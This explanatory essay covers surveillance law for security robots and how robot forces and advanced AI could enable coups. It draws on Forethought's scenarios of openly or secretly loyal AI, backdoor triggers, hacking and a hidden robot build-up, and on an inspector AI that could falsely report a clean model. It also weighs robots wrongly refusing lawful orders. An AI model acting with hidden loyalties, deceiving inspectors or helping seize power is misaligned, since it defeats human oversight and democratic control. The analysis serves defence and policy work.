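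The limits don't cover number plates or phone signals, and looser rules apply when police search recorded video later. In 2025 Hungary changed its law to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Part of the dispute was whether the searches would count as live. A robot that uploaded its video every few minutes would raise the same question.

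### Where private guards fall outside the rules

New York's POST Act covers only the police, and local surveillance laws generally cover only city agencies. American constitutional limits on searches apply to government, not to a shopping centre's guards. The EU's ban on live face recognition applies only to law enforcement, though European data protection law restricts how companies use face data.

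Some American laws restrict how private companies use face recognition. Illinois requires them to get consent before collecting face data, and Portland, Oregon, bans them from using face recognition in places open to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair practices. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, because false matches from its fixed cameras had led staff to follow customers, search them or order them to leave. A mobile robot using the same faulty watchlist could also have followed those customers to their cars.

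People filmed by a private robot may find it hard even to learn the rules. Knightscope's 2024 policy is written for its clients, the companies and cities that lease the robots. Its *Website Privacy Policy* covers only visitors to its website, so passers-by cannot learn from it how long a robot keeps video of them.

The example town could require its contractors to follow the same rules on logs, deletion periods and audits as its police. It couldn't use a contract to bind the shopping centre next door, whose robots might film the same pavement and whose managers could choose to give the video to the police.

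## Robot forces and the seizure of power

Someone who controlled a country's entire robot force could misuse thousands of robots at once, perhaps to overthrow the government or to stay in office after losing an election. The argument that robots would make this easier is that rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Robots could replace many of those people, so whoever controlled the robots would need fewer supporters.

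### When soldiers refuse

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers feared a massacre. But some militiamen had stayed away, three local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, and no clear order to attack came from Berlin. The police let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

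In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. But the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was holding out, and some tank crews moved to defend it. The coup collapsed within three days.

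An officer's refusal to use force against civilians doesn't always prevent it. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, his soldiers advanced under other officers, and the troops who cleared the city in June killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

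The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. That link may exist partly because soldiers have more reason to desert a government that is already losing.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes a theory of coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (August 2025). According to the book, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army already supports them, which can become true if nobody contradicts it. Davidson infers that a tenth of an army might be enough to take power, even if most of the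 other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers can't safely find out how many of their colleagues agree with them.

### Fewer people to persuade

Suppose the example town's mayor loses an election and asks the police chief to seal off the town hall before the winner can take office. If the chief needs 200 human guards, and each has a 1 per cent chance of warning the council in advance, the chance that at least one of them does so is

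$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If the chief uses 200 robots with 19 supervisors instead, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. Nobody else has to know about the order if the chief can send it alone.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but in practice people watch one another. In Leipzig, each person who stayed away made it easier for others to do the same. In Beijing, most officers could see their colleagues obeying. Replacing guards with robots removes some of the people who might refuse and makes it harder for those who remain to find one another.

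Robots could also help a ruler keep power after a takeover. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because much of society was dissatisfied and the country needed people's cooperation. A ruler whose labour robots could maintain the electricity supply and collect the rubbish would be under less pressure to give up power. In the example town, a strike would involve 14 supervisors rather than 150 cleaners and porters.

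### Forethought's routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument by considering AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that fully replaced soldiers. The researchers describe three ways it would make coups easier.

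An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival power. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and when the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey the head of state. No one has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. A head of state often has lawful authority over the army, so a demand for obedience would look normal, and in a crisis there would be little time to question it.

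AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to create one. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually an army might test robots that run on one of these models and still buy them. Models can already hide their intentions, as the robot planners with secret trigger words did, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

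The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Forethought expects rising costs to drive some developers out, and the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead. A government could also merge the leading projects for security reasons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could accumulate power undetected by using its best AI only internally.

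Forethought describes four routes from these conditions to a military takeover.

| Route | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A leader orders openly loyal robots to seize power | Widespread use of robot soldiers |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone outside the chain of command activates the robots | Widespread use, and inspections that missed the loyalty |
| Hacking | A small group disables some robots and takes over others | Widespread use, and far better hacking tools than the defenders have |
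| Secret build-up | A company or official has automated factories make a new force | AI that can design and build weapons with hardly any people |

AI could also assist a more familiar kind of takeover, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the courts and the legislature. Cheap surveillance, selective prosecution of opponents and better political strategy would all help the leader do this without robots.

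The flawed chain of command is the most plausible of the four routes in the table, because it requires neither secrecy nor a technical breakthrough. Davidson told AXRP that a literal reading of American law might not forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president, although such an army would violate the Constitution's intent. Secret build-up is the least plausible, because a hidden factory would need metal, motors, electricity and deliveries, any of which outsiders could notice.

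Forethought's scenarios are invented, so they can show how a coup might work but not how likely one is. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". Davidson reasoned in part that a coup might need two steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which would give 16 per cent, then suggested that the estimate should perhaps be higher because either a company or a president could be responsible. More than 200 coups have succeeded since 1950, but they are rare in established democracies, and none is known to have relied on a robot force.

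### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, Elon Musk said he wanted more voting power in the company, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. He asked investors whether he could build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over that army. He suggested a voting share in the mid-20s per cent, which would be enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) also quotes the last remark. Shareholders approved his pay plan two weeks later.

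Musk was arguing about shareholder votes, and elsewhere in the call he described Optimus as a worker, so it would be unfair to treat his remarks as evidence of a planned coup. But he was right that control of a robot maker could bring influence over its robots. Tesla's shareholders choose who runs the company, without a vote from the people who live near the robots.

Being able to fire Musk is a safeguard, but it depends on his access being revoked afterwards. A dismissed chief executive whose credentials still worked could, like the town's dismissed supervisor, control the robots without having the authority to command them.

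### Losing influence without a coup

A population could lose much of its power over the police and the army without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the security forces. A government can't antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or harm the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both checks.

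In the example town, this could happen through a series of reasonable decisions. The council might buy ten patrol robots after a budget cut, then twenty more when several officers retire. Crime and bribery might both fall. After 15 years the town would still hold elections, but an unpopular mayor would no longer have to worry that the police might refuse to enforce an unpopular order.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so can become less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports their argument, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. A country that automates its police might similarly keep its freedoms if its courts, elections and press already work well.

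The safeguards against a coup would do little here, because every order in the example is lawful and no robot has a hidden loyalty. A town could instead require a minimum share of its police to be human. This would cost more each year as robots got cheaper, and every new council would be tempted to lower the minimum. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the wider process they describe.

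### Batteries, repairs and rival armies

The sheer number of robots is a weaker obstacle than it might seem. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, each of which usually has several hundred soldiers. Suppose a usurper needs 2,000 robots on the streets of a capital at once. If half the fleet is charging at any time, and a fifth of all the robots are out of order, the usurper needs

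$$\frac{2{,}000}{0.5 \times 0.8} = 5{,}000$$

robots. Agibot alone shipped nearly twice that many humanoids in the first half of 2026. But they went to many different buyers, often for entertainment or research, and there is no evidence that they could hold a street against a hostile crowd.

The need to recharge would limit how long the usurper's robots could stay out. If opponents cut the electricity, the average robot would have half its battery left, or about 45 minutes with Spot's 90-minute battery. The usurper could then keep half the working robots on the street at a time for about 90 minutes. Generators and spare batteries would extend this, but people would have to deliver fuel for the generators.

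Robots also need people to free them when they get stuck and to repair them. If a robot runs for *m* hours on average before it needs help, and the need arises at random, the share still running after *t* hours of work without any help is

$$S = e^{-t/m}$$

If the Nanchang factory robots needed an intervention every 23 hours on average, the worse of the two rates considered, half the fleet would stop after about 16 hours of work without technicians. At the better rate, one intervention every 380 hours, this would take about 263 hours, or three weeks at 12 hours a day. Technicians who walked out could therefore stop a coup almost as quickly as soldiers who refused to fight, but only at the worse rate. At the better rate, the robots might already have carried out the coup, since the one in Moscow lasted only three days.

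Spare parts matter more for holding power than for seizing it. A dictator who relied on foreign motors or chips could stockpile them before the coup, but other countries could refuse to sell more after the coup. In October 2025 Musk told investors that humanoids had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to make many parts itself. He said production would grow only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest, least lucky thing" among 10,000 different items.

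A rival army is the hardest obstacle to remove. Patrol robots like the K5 have no weapons or robotic arms, and soldiers could easily push them aside. Robots might also be worse than soldiers at the kind of bluff that Singh describes. Troops hesitate to resist a coup partly because they don't want to kill their colleagues, and that reluctance wouldn't apply to shooting robots. The bluff could still work if the troops believed that most of the human army had also joined the coup.

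Robots that maintained other robots would remove some of these limits but not all of them.

| Limit | Effect of robots that maintain robots |
|---|---|
| Charging | Robots could swap batteries without people, but would still need electricity |
| Repair | Technicians would lose most of their power to refuse |
| Spare parts | Little change unless robots also ran the mines, chip plants and factories |
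| Rival armed forces | Little change unless robots replaced those forces too |

The argument's other premises are also some way from being true. Police robot fleets are still small, and people still make the arrests. No country appears to have given one person direct control of enough capable robots to replace even a few battalions. But software is improving much faster than robot hands, batteries and supply chains, so the danger could grow quickly once the hardware is good enough.

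### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

The most direct safeguard is to design robots to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers already have a duty to do in some cases. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their bosses but not to the law. Such an agent would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble because, unlike a human official, it would not fear going to prison. The paper therefore proposes that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders, and should exclude from that work any agents that can't be shown to do so.

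Their proposal mainly concerns AI that works through a computer, though it also includes the operation of military drones. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes AI agents more broadly, as able to act in "virtual or real-world environments", which would cover a patrol robot.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers no longer have to translate each law into computer code, because AI models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They would also impose legal duties on the AI agents themselves. A robot can't pay a fine, but it could have legal duties without being a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

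It is harder to settle who decides what is unlawful. Forethought considers three answers and finds a problem with each:

- The robot could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. But the writers might have intentions that nobody else could detect from the text.
- It could follow the rulings of a court or committee. The committee could then stage a coup by declaring its own orders lawful.
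- It could interpret the rules itself, in which case somebody might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Davidson suggests a variation in which the robot predicts what judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This would stop a corrupt court from simply commanding the robots, but people could dispute what counts as good faith, and developers would decide how the robot learned to recognise it.

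A robot may also lack the facts it needs to judge whether an order is lawful. An order to keep everyone out of the town hall is lawful during a gas leak but unlawful if the aim is to keep out a newly elected mayor. A usurper could hide that aim by falsely reporting a leak. Human guards might notice that nobody could smell gas and that the previous mayor was still inside.

An update could also remove the robots' duty to refuse, so this safeguard depends on threshold approval for updates.

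Governments could instead decline to use AI agents for such work. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is wise in general, because AI could improve public services, governments may need AI to oversee other AI, and foreign rivals might use it anyway. These reasons are weaker for patrol robots. A town doesn't need patrol robots to oversee other AI, and it isn't competing with neighbouring towns to deploy them. A small council that is unsure about the other safeguards could reasonably choose not to buy patrol robots.

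### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's robots wouldn't affect the whole force. Since those suppliers could still use the same AI model, Forethought also recommends that the models come from different developers.

Davidson proposes going further by using two developers' AI in each robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if it misbehaves. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25 per cent. But the chance that at least one is compromised is nearly 10 per cent, and a compromised shutdown system could disable the robot when someone needed it. For most patrols this risk is worth accepting, because a stopped robot does less harm than a disloyal one. The arrangement protects people only if the uncompromised system detects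 misbehaviour in time.

### A cap on each commander

Forethought also recommends that no one person should direct enough military robots to stage a coup. Different robots could report to different officers, or large groups of robots could need approval from several people.

Suppose the example town allowed each commander only 40 of its 200 robots. A plotter would need three of the five commanders to control a majority. But if Davidson is right that a tenth of a force can succeed while the rest do nothing, 20 robots loyal to the plotter might be enough, which is half of what each commander would have. A cap therefore works much better if the other commanders have a duty to respond when one group of robots acts unlawfully. A rule that robots should stop and wait during any confusion would help the plotter.

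A low cap also makes emergencies harder to manage, because responding to a flood might require all 200 robots to follow one plan. It limits only the people who give orders, so it doesn't restrain an administrator who can change every robot's software.

### Local and national command

A country could also divide command among its town councils. A thousand towns like the one in the example would have 200,000 robots in total. Under one national command, a usurper could try to bring all of them over with a single order. If each council commanded its own 200, the usurper would have to win over many councils, and some would probably refuse and warn the rest.

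However, local command can protect local abuse. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in the army's 101st Airborne Division to protect the students. If only local officials had commanded troops, the governor might have kept the students out.

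A national government could keep the power to override local commanders, subject to quick approval by a court. This would have allowed Eisenhower's intervention, but a usurper would then have to capture one court instead of 1,000 councils. The override could expire after a few days unless the legislature renewed it. Dividing control among towns provides little protection if they all use the same manufacturer's server.

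### Inspecting for hidden loyalty

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before entrusting them with power. Ordinary tests could miss a hidden loyalty or a hidden trigger, so Forethought wants independent inspectors to examine the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it and that code's change history.

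Inspectors may still miss a hidden loyalty if the developer has much better AI than they do. If they use the developer's AI to help, it could have the same loyalty and report that everything is fine. Inspection would therefore be least reliable when one developer is far ahead of the others, which is also when Forethought thinks the risk of a coup would be greatest.

Developers can make later tampering easier to detect. Forethought suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of the model immediately after training and storing copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint later changes, somebody has altered the model. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the original was clean, though. A compromised robot might also report the old fingerprint while running something else, so inspectors would need to remove some robots from service without notice and examine their hardware.

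### Should a robot be able to refuse?

These safeguards do not settle whether robots should be able to refuse orders. A robot that always obeys will serve a usurper who gains control of it, but one that can refuse may defy an elected government, possibly when the government is right.

Supporters of robot obedience can argue that voters can hold elected leaders accountable but have no say over a robot's judgement. A mistaken refusal could also do serious harm. If Eisenhower had sent robots to Little Rock and they had refused his order as unlawful, the students would have had no protection. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust military AI with such judgements, since today's systems leave legal compliance to their human operators.

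Frequent refusals would also disrupt ordinary work. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the robots recognise 99 per cent of unlawful orders but also wrongly refuse 1 per cent of lawful ones. They would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Supervisors would soon demand an override, which a usurper could also use. A short list of forbidden acts, such as using force against people or blocking a legislature, would produce far fewer mistaken refusals than a general duty to judge every order.

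Supporters of refusal reply that always obeying is also a political choice, because it favours whoever has control. But even they might not want robots that follow the law in every case. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Robots that enforced every law perfectly could prevent a justified rebellion as well as a coup. Davidson accepted the objection and said that a country which automates its army will build in some answer to which side its robots take in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

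One compromise is to let robots refuse some orders to act but never an order to stop. A robot would then decline to clear a peaceful protest, but it wouldn't fight the police who came to switch it off. This avoids the worst outcome for a legitimate government, a robot force that resists it. But a usurper could switch off the robots guarding a parliament and send people or other robots in past them. A town that adopted this rule should therefore have human guards at its council chamber and wherever it counts votes.
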